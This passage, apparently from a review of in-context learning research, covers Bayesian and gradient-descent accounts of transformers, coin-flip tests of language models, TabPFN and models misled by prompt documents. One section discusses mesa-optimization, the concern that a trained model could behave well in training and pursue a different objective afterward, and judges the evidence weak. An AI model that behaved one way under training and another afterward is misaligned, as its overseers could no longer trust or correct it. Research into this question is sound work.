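On permuted labels, the network made the same mistake as the Bayes predictor and incurred the same 2.3 bits of loss, although these labels fall outside the training family and nothing in the training loss required the two to match there. The network could have used the new dependence between the two parts of the token, or its predictions could have become erratic, as they did on sums of lines and waves. The match is therefore good evidence that the network had learned to treat the two parts as separate chains.

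The evidence is weaker for the rest of the Bayesian calculation. In a long sequence, R depends only on treating the chains as independent and not on the prior over their transition probabilities, so a network that kept two tables of counts and smoothed them crudely would approach the same 2.237 bits. The prior matters more early in the sequence, where the models matched the Bayes predictor less closely. After 32 tokens with permuted labels, the two-layer model's regret was 0.21 bits above the Bayes predictor's at L = 4, and the four-layer models' was 0.06 bits above.

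The coin models show that a transformer may not match its Bayes predictor on data from outside the training family. Given a coin with a 40% chance of heads, the Bayes predictor for 20% and 80% coins soon assigns almost all probability to the 20% coin, which gives it a regret of 0.151 bits per flip. The transformer trained on those two coins had a regret of 0.130 bits after 256 flips, so it did better than the Bayes predictor. When a coin switched from 20% to 80% after 128 flips, their regrets differed by up to 0.17 bits. The model trained on uniformly distributed biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayes predictor in all the same tests.

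The likely reason is how much of the test data resembled the training data. A 40% coin gives about 102 heads in 256 flips, which is eight standard deviations above the expected number for a 20% coin, so the first model had almost never trained on such a count. The second had trained on every proportion of heads. With permuted labels, each half of the token still looks like an ordinary Markov chain and only the combination is unusual, so a network that processes the halves separately would receive little unfamiliar input.

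Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior. They propose that attention selects the relevant earlier tokens and adds up counts, and that the feed-forward blocks turn the counts into a prediction suited to the prior. For secret tables, they suggest that further layers compare the counts of different tokens to find which ones share a value, since no network could try 259 million tables. The gap was largest at 256 tokens, where several tables are still plausible and the averaging is hardest. This fits their proposal, but they did not examine the attention patterns or intervene on them.

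### Rules that change partway through a prompt

Feder and Urbanke trained their models on sources that never change, and the models recovered slowly when a source did change. At L = 4, with both tables replaced after 256 tokens, the transformer's regret was still 0.416 bits after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.066 without a change. The Bayes predictor for unchanging sources did no better, with a regret of 0.417 bits, because it kept counting examples from before the change.

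Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, included such changes in training. Each prompt had 30 regression examples, and the weights changed from w₁ to an independent w₂ at a random point between the 10th and 20th example. For these data, the Bayes predictor averages over the possible points of change:

ŷ = Σₖ αₖ mₖ

Here mₖ is the ridge prediction from the examples after point k, and αₖ is the posterior probability that the change happened there.

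Suppose there is one weight with prior variance 9, the noise variance is 1, and three examples with x = 1 have the labels 3, −3 and −3. The weight changed after either the first or the second example, with equal prior probability. Given the labels, a change after the first is about 5,000 times as likely, because a change after the second would require the same weight to produce both 3 and −3. The predictor therefore uses almost only the last two labels and estimates the new weight at −2.84. Ridge regression on all three examples would give −0.96.

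Dudley and colleagues construct a transformer that approximates this average with a fixed number of layers. The first layer computes running sums over the examples. Separate attention heads then retrieve the sums at each possible point of change, and subtracting these leaves the sums for the examples after that point. Feed-forward blocks perform the remaining computations. The number of heads grows with the number of possible points, so this step needs only one head if the point of change is known.

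The printed formula for αₖ wrongly omits the examples before the change, on the grounds that their contribution cancels. It doesn't cancel, because each k assigns different examples to the first rule. In the small prompt, the printed formula would make a change after the second example more than three times as likely as one after the first. The construction is easy to repair because the network also has the sums up to each k.

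The trained models differed in what information they received about the change through their position encodings. Some received none, some received the range of points where it could occur, and others received the exact point, either in advance or only afterward. In tests, the change always came after the 12th example.

Every model's error jumped at the change. A model given the change point in advance returned to the error it would have with no examples, the lowest possible at that point. The other models' errors were almost ten times as large because they still applied the old rule with high confidence. A model that received the change point only afterward caught up after one example, while models that never received it needed several. Those models also did worse before the change, since their predictions had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened.

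Models given the point in advance closely matched ridge regression on the current rule's examples, and models given only the range closely matched the Bayesian average. Models given neither behaved the same way as those given the range, because the range was the same throughout training. In a further experiment, the new weights were nearly the negative of the old ones, so the old examples remained useful. The informed model used them about as well as the best predictor for those data. Results were similar for a system whose next state depends linearly on its current one.

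They also added the time to the nearest known policy change as an input to an existing network for tabular data. This reduced the network's error by about 25% when it forecast infectious diseases in Thailand shortly before a change. The comparison model did not have the dates, so the gain shows that advance notice is useful, but not that the network can detect a change by itself.

The two studies show how much a transformer's response to a change depends on its training. Transformers trained on constant sources kept using old evidence after a change, while those trained on changing rules stopped using it within a few examples. Both behaved roughly like the Bayes predictor for their own training data. However, the test prompts of Dudley and colleagues were not a shift from their models' training data, because the change fell well within the training range. A second change, or one after the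 25th example, would have tested whether the models had learned to detect changes in general.

### Assumptions and the effects of changing them

| Assumption about the data | Finding under it | What happened when researchers changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs have the same variance in training and at test (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) | One linear-attention layer comes close to the right weights in long prompts | Inputs c times as large multiplied its estimate by c² |
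| All training prompts have the same input covariance (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) | GPT-2 models fail on inputs with much larger variance | Varied training inputs helped, but not enough to match least squares at 9 times the variance |
| All classes are equally common (Chan and colleagues) | Models learn in context or memorize, but not both | With a Zipf exponent of 1, one model did both |
| Each prompt follows one function family (Yadlowsky and colleagues) | The model identifies the family and predicts almost as well as a specialist | Predictions for sums of lines and waves became erratic |
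| Task vectors come from one subspace (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*) | The model fails on other subspaces | Training on several subspaces let it handle the angles between them |
| Token labels reveal the pairs (Feder and Urbanke) | Two layers come close to the Bayes predictor | Secret tables in training required eight layers; permuted labels at test cost about 2.3 bits per token at L = 4 |
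| Coins land heads 20% or 80% of the time (Feder and Urbanke) | The transformer follows the Bayes predictor | On a 40% coin, its regret was 0.130 bits instead of 0.151 |
| The source never changes (Feder and Urbanke) | After a change at test, the model recovers slowly | Models that Dudley and colleagues trained on changing rules recovered within several examples |

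## Applying the results to language models and tabular predictors

In the small experiments, researchers choose how to generate the tasks and can often calculate the best possible prediction, but they can do neither for a language model trained on ordinary text.

| | Small experiment | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Tasks from a known prior | Text from many sources, with no known prior |
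| Form of a training sequence | Examples of one task, then a query | Continuous text that rarely consists of matching pairs |
| Role of the examples in a prompt | They contain the information needed to work out the rule | They often only indicate which familiar task the user wants |
| Best possible predictor | A formula or a numerical estimate | Unknown |

Shen and colleagues object that most of the gradient-descent studies trained their models on the same kind of task they tested. This training adapts a model to inputs that consist of a list of pairs and a query. A language model develops in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text, and they consider it misleading to use the same name for both abilities.

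For the prompt "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Australia →", the right answer is Canberra if the task is to name the capital and Sydney if it is to name the largest city. Both rules fit both examples, so the choice depends on the model's prior. Neither city's name appears in the prompt, so the model must also have learned the name during training. A regression prompt with enough examples, by contrast, contains everything needed for the answer.

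### Inferring a document's hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) is the best-known Bayesian account of in-context learning in language models, and it is older than most of the regression experiments. Xie, Liang and colleagues suppose that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how its text continues. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. When it is then given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it can infer the same concept and continue "Marie Curie was" with a nationality.

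In their mathematical version, each concept is a hidden Markov model. The document moves through a chain of hidden states, each state produces a token, and the concept sets the transition probabilities. A prompt consists of n independent examples from one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Such prompts are improbable as documents, because a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed. Let D be the average evidence in one example for the true concept over a wrong one, and ε a bound on the misleading evidence from the unnatural jumps. The odds of the wrong concept then shrink roughly like

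exp(−n(D − ε))

With D = 2 and ε = 1.5, they fall by a factor of about 150 after ten examples. Doubling the length of each example might raise D to 4 without changing ε, and two examples would then give the same reduction. If D exceeds ε for every wrong concept, the prediction becomes optimal as n grows.

The theorem assumes a model that has learned the document distribution perfectly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents did better when prompts had more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when all the training documents had the same concept, when the transitions were random, and when the prompts came from five new concepts.

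| Model, 50-token vocabulary | Validation loss on documents | Accuracy with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer beat the 12-layer one with the same loss, but the confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap. The LSTM's results are better evidence that document loss doesn't determine accuracy on prompts. Because the prompts are unlikely as documents, errors on them add very little to the training loss.

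The failure on new concepts doesn't show that language models can only select among concepts they have already seen. A predictor that had memorized its five training concepts would fail in the same way, and Raventós and colleagues found that regression models go beyond their training tasks only when trained on thousands of tasks. Ordinary text presumably contains far more than five concepts, but nobody knows how to count them.

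### Martingale tests on language models

If a model treats its examples as independent draws from one hidden distribution, its predictions must satisfy the martingale condition, which means they shouldn't change on average when the model adds its own simulated data to the prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this condition on Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Their motivating example is a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the condition fails, the prediction for a patient can depend on whether the model simulates that patient first or last.

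Researchers gave the models sequences of coin flips, Gaussian numbers or invented patient records, and the models generated many continuations. The researchers then checked whether averages over the continuations stayed within the range expected from a Bayesian model.

- **Coins.** After 50 observed flips, most models passed with continuations of 25 flips. The main exception was GPT-4. With continuations of 100 flips, failures were more frequent.
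- **Gaussian numbers.** With a mean of −1, 100 observations and continuations of 50, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- **Patient records.** Each record stated whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference.

Falck and colleagues expected long continuations to be less reliable because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers. They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as they observed more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate.

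"Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective" concludes that it is not. This is right for Bayesian models in which the order of the examples doesn't matter, the only kind the paper tests. Xie and colleagues instead model documents with hidden Markov models. A Bayesian predictor for such documents accounts for links between neighboring examples, so its forecasts need not be a martingale, and reordering the examples can change its answer. In their experiments, accuracy did vary by 10 to 40 percentage points between orderings of the same four examples. The two papers are therefore compatible, but defending the Bayesian account this way makes it much harder to test, because nobody can write down the prior over real documents and derive its predictions.

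Later training also makes these results harder to apply to language models. Developers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow instructions, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why both did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3. The proof that the best predictor is Bayesian applies to a model trained only to predict its data, so it does not cover the probabilities of a model later trained to give helpful answers.

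### Newer coin-flip experiments

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested several open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, by measuring the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. With no flips in the prompt, every model favored heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction training, which generally stayed between 60% and 80% heads. Including actual flip results in the prompt worked much better. Three flips improved the predictions significantly, though even 100 did not bring them fully into line with the coin's bias.

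In a test of how the models update, the coin's probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, reacted too slowly to match the models. A modified rule fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly. It keeps running counts of heads (α) and tails (β), multiplies both by a discount γ before adding each new flip, and predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). With γ = 0.95 and both counts starting at 1, this rule gives heads an average probability of about 0.54 ten flips after the change, compared with 0.66 for equal counting.

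Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors and regard the updates as broadly Bayesian. However, they fitted the discount γ to each model after seeing its predictions, and any γ below 1 makes the order of the flips matter. That is wrong for a coin that never changes but reasonable for one that might, and much ordinary text does change topic or style partway through. For any γ, the expected next forecast under this rule equals the current one, so the rule satisfies the martingale condition and the discount can't explain the drift that Falck and colleagues found in long continuations.

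Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found errors in how language models update their predictions. They tested seven instruction-trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and predicted the next flip each time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models frequently went too far toward 0 or 100%. For the smaller models, the results also depended on whether the flips arrived one at a time or all in one prompt.

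A poor Beta prior can't explain the larger models' overconfidence. With such a prior, the Bayesian forecast always lies between the prior mean and the observed frequency, so after 75 heads in 100 flips it can't exceed 75% unless the prior mean does. The wording of the question might explain the overconfidence instead. The prompt asked the model to predict the next flip and offered two options. To be right as often as possible, the model should always answer "heads" once heads is more likely. A model trained to choose the best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" and still have an accurate estimate of the coin's bias.

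Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models use what they infer. The models saw movie ratings from one of four types of user and had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another movie. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their rating predictions didn't reliably improve. A Bayes predictor would forecast the rating by averaging over the possible types, so better beliefs about the type should improve its forecasts.

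### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

The best-known claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) by Dai and colleagues. They start from linear attention, whose output for a query vector q can be written as

(W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here W₀ is the contribution of the query's own text, and the sum contains the values vᵢ and keys kᵢ of the example tokens. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products to its weight matrix, each of an error signal and an input, so Dai and colleagues interpret attention to the examples as an implicit gradient step. But attention produces the products vᵢkᵢᵀ whatever the values contain. Their sum is a gradient step for the task only if the values act as error signals for a loss that measures success at the task, and the formula gives no reason to think they do. The weight updates of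 Dherin and colleagues have the same problem.

Their experiments are more relevant. The researchers gave a GPT-style model examples in a prompt, fine-tuned a copy of it on the same examples, and measured whether the two procedures changed its internal vectors in similar ways. The fine-tuning updated only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt, so some of the similarities were by design. The two procedures changed the vectors in more similar directions than random changes would have. Random changes are a weak baseline, because both procedures improve the model at the same task.

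Deutch and colleagues found that one of the measures can be high even for random changes, because it rescales the vectors to length 1 before taking their differences. Suppose the original vector z has length 1, and two unrelated random changes, r and r′, each have length √3 and are perpendicular to z and to each other. Then z + r and z + r′ both have length 2. After rescaling, their differences from z point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both contain −z, their cosine similarity is 0.25 instead of 0.

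They removed the rescaling, made the attention-map measure compare changes as well, and added an untrained network as a baseline. The table shows how similar the effects of prompting and fine-tuning are on five text-classification datasets.

| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention maps, trained | Attention maps, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
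| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Training made no consistent difference for attention outputs. For attention maps, the trained model scored clearly higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on SST2 and Subj, so the claim that untrained models do at least as well is too strong for this measure. All the similarities are low, given that identical changes would score 1.

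Deutch and colleagues also note that fine-tuning changes early layers using errors passed back from later ones, whereas information within a prompt flows only forward, so an early layer can't depend on a later one. They built a variant of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that prediction. Across six datasets, this variant raised the average similarity to prompting from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention maps.

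Shen and colleagues tested whether the order of the examples affects the output. Batch gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order has no effect. When they gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent on the model's weights. It is weaker evidence against Dai and colleagues, whose fine-tuning took the examples one by one, so that order could matter. It doesn't rule out gradient descent on a small internal model. With causal attention, the model processes early examples without access to later ones, so the result of more than one step depends on the order.

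They also compared LLaMA's weights with the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a poor test, because one could rotate the network's internal vectors and adjust all its matrices to match, which would remove nearly all the zeros without changing the computation. Their objection to the step size is better. The construction's output matrix contains η/n, the step size divided by the number of examples, so fixed weights are right for only one number of examples, whereas language models accept prompts of any length.

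Dai and colleagues compare prompting with fine-tuning the language model itself, while the regression studies describe gradient descent on a small model inside the network, made up of a few temporary numbers. Deutch and colleagues emphasize that these are separate hypotheses. Their results and those of Shen and colleagues are mainly evidence against the idea that prompting works like fine-tuning. The small-model hypothesis remains untested in language models for most tasks, because nobody has specified what small model would learn to complete "Australia →", or what loss it would minimize.

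### Whether this is mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimization* in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) to describe a trained model that is itself an optimizer, one that searches for outputs or plans that score well on some internal objective. They worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training, so a model could behave well during training and pursue a different objective afterward. If transformers run gradient descent inside their layers, they might seem to be the first natural examples.

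In the regression experiments, which best support this reading, transformers learned procedures that nobody had programmed. Von Oswald and colleagues found a gradient step in a trained layer, and Fu and colleagues found that the error fell from layer to layer in their deeper networks.

The case is much weaker for language models. The closest match with plain gradient descent is in a single layer of linear attention, which a kernel smoother describes just as well without any optimization. The match was worse with softmax attention or more layers. The regression models also trained only on complete regression problems, so their success can't show that a text predictor would develop an optimizer by accident. To answer a prompt about capital cities, a language model may only need to recognize the task and recall the answer.

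Even a perfect demonstration of gradient descent inside a language model would not show that the model has goals in the sense that concerned Hubinger and colleagues. An internal regression solver adjusts an estimate w to reduce the squared error on the examples in one prompt. It can affect only the prediction, and its estimate disappears when the prompt ends. A model that pursued a goal would choose actions by their expected consequences, and would switch to other actions if the first ones stopped working. The bandit models that Chen and colleagues tested come slightly closer, because they output a choice of arm. But DPT learned to make those choices by predicting labels for the best arm, so even these models need not contain a search for reward.

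The regression results make one part of the concern more plausible, since they show that ordinary training can produce an iterative procedure that nobody specified. Testing whether training also produces objectives that persist across situations requires different experiments, in which a model acts and its actions have consequences.

### Predictors for tables

Some tabular predictors are built by training transformers on artificial tasks. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2021) introduced this kind of model, called a *prior-data fitted network*. The developer writes a program that generates random datasets, then trains a transformer to predict hidden labels in each dataset from the remaining rows. A user then puts a real table into the prompt, with labeled rows as examples and unlabeled rows as queries, and the network predicts the missing labels without changing its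 weights. If training succeeds, the predictions approximate the posterior predictive distribution under the prior that the program defines.

TabPFN applies this to ordinary tables, such as patient records or sales data. Its generator draws random *structural causal models*, in which each variable is a function of some other variables plus noise. A very simple one might be

A = noise,  B = tanh(2A) + noise,  C = A − B + noise

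The generator could record B and C as the columns of a table and use "A is above 0" as the label. In another dataset, the label might be an effect of the columns instead of a cause. The generator also varies the number of variables, their connections and the functions, and turns some numeric values into categories. The prior therefore consists of assumptions about real tables, for example that fairly simple causal structures are common.

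These assumptions work well on many real tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025) that the second version of TabPFN outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, from November 2025, extended the range to about 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. These comparisons measure accuracy on held-out rows. They can't show how close the network is to the Bayes predictor for its prior, because the prior is too complicated for anyone to compute that predictor.

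The effect of badly fitting assumptions depends on whether the prior makes the truth improbable or rules it out. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a predictor's prior is equivalent to having already seen 20 heads and 20 tails.

| Flips observed | Heads | Forecast with that prior | Forecast with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

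A prior that gives the true relationship low probability makes the predictor learn slowly, but more data eventually correct it. If the prior excludes the true relationship, more data may not help. In Feder and Urbanke's experiment, permuting the token labels led to a permanent loss of more than two bits per token. For tables, one assumption that can exclude the true relationship is that the rows are exchangeable. This assumption fails when the relationship changes over time, as in the disease forecasts of Dudley and colleagues, where adding the dates of policy changes as an input reduced the error. A different problem arises with tables much larger than those in training, where the network may no longer approximate any Bayes predictor.

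Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin warn in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) that data from a badly specified generator can systematically misrepresent the population of interest. They regard simulations based on user-chosen equations, such as TabPFN's generator, as typically oversimplified and hard to specify when there are many variables. Many of their warnings concern analysts who mix artificial records with real ones and treat both as observations. TabPFN users don't do this, because the artificial tables affect only how the network predicts. They can therefore check the generator's assumptions on their own data by hiding some known labels and comparing the network's predictions with those of a conventional method.

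### Models that follow misleading examples

Training data can also determine whether a model relies on its prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) proposes that when training prompts are full of useful information, a model learns to store less of it in its weights. The model should then do badly when the prompt is uninformative or wrong.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained small transformers, with up to 7.5 million parameters, on four families of artificial tasks. Each training prompt contained examples of an operation and a final query, and they varied the number of examples. During testing, the examples followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. For the operation NOT, correct examples map ¬0 to 1 and ¬1 to 0, while misleading ones map ¬0 to 0 and ¬1 to 1. A model that had stored the symbol's meaning could ignore the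 misleading examples.

Models that had trained with more examples followed the misleading examples more on operations with bits and with strings of letters. For bits, this held even when every model received 128 examples at test, so the cause lies in training. The number of training examples made no difference for digit-by-digit arithmetic modulo 10. Results for a Caesar cipher, which shifts every digit by the same amount, deviated from this pattern only at the longest length. A single example reveals the shift in a Caesar cipher, so an easily available answer in the prompt doesn't by itself make a model depend on the prompt.

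Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to rely on the examples when this is the simpler solution. As evidence, they report that the average size of the training gradients fell with the number of examples only for bits and strings. Gradient size is an indirect measure of simplicity. Gradients also tend to shrink when a model reaches a low loss quickly, so the smaller gradients could be a result of using the examples rather than the reason for it.

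In the main language-model experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight single-sentence documents written by another language model. In one condition, all eight supported the correct answer, and in another, all eight came from an unrelated subject. The researchers then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, with misleading ones, and with none. The table gives the average accuracy. The first number in each cell is for models trained with unrelated documents, and the second is for models trained with supporting ones.

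| Model | Supporting documents at test | No documents at test | Misleading documents at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.7% → 73.8% | 28.6% → 23.2% | 25.6% → 8.9% |
| 4 billion | 81.2% → 87.8% | 54.4% → 49.1% | 39.0% → 22.3% |
| 14 billion | 86.3% → 89.8% | 64.7% → 58.4% | 43.0% → 28.5% |

Training on supporting documents made the models better at using good information and much easier to mislead. Their accuracy hardly changed when they received eight unrelated documents instead of none, so a change in format doesn't explain their lower accuracy without documents. The proposed explanation, that the models stored less knowledge, fits the smallest model best. It scored 23.4% without documents before fine-tuning, and training on supporting documents left that score unchanged, while training on unrelated ones raised it. The largest model fell from 63.5% to 58.4%, which a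 failure to store new knowledge would not cause alone.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned either only the attention layers or only the feed-forward blocks, using supporting documents in both cases. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training only the attention layers gave 9 points higher accuracy with supporting documents and 10 points lower accuracy with misleading ones. This fits the idea that attention retrieves information from the prompt, while the feed-forward blocks store much of the information learned in training.

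They tested the effect of longer training sequences by pretraining models with 20 to 750 million parameters on books. All the models received the same number of tokens, in windows of 512 to 32,768. Accuracy on questions without supporting text was highest with windows of about 2,000 tokens, and the loss on ordinary text was lowest at about 8,000. When they filled the long windows of the two smallest models with unrelated 512-token pieces, the loss on ordinary text hardly changed with window length, so both the initial improvement and the later worsening depended on related text earlier in the window. These experiments didn't include misleading prompts, and the largest model was far smaller than current language models.

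None of the models in the fine-tuning or artificial-task experiments were trained on misleading information. Trusting the prompt was never a mistake during training, so the training loss did not push them to rely on stored knowledge when the two disagreed. A Bayes predictor for the same data could also favor the prompt. Training on some prompts with wrong documents would show whether the models can learn to judge a prompt's reliability, much as the models of Dudley and colleagues learned to discard old examples once their training included changing rules.
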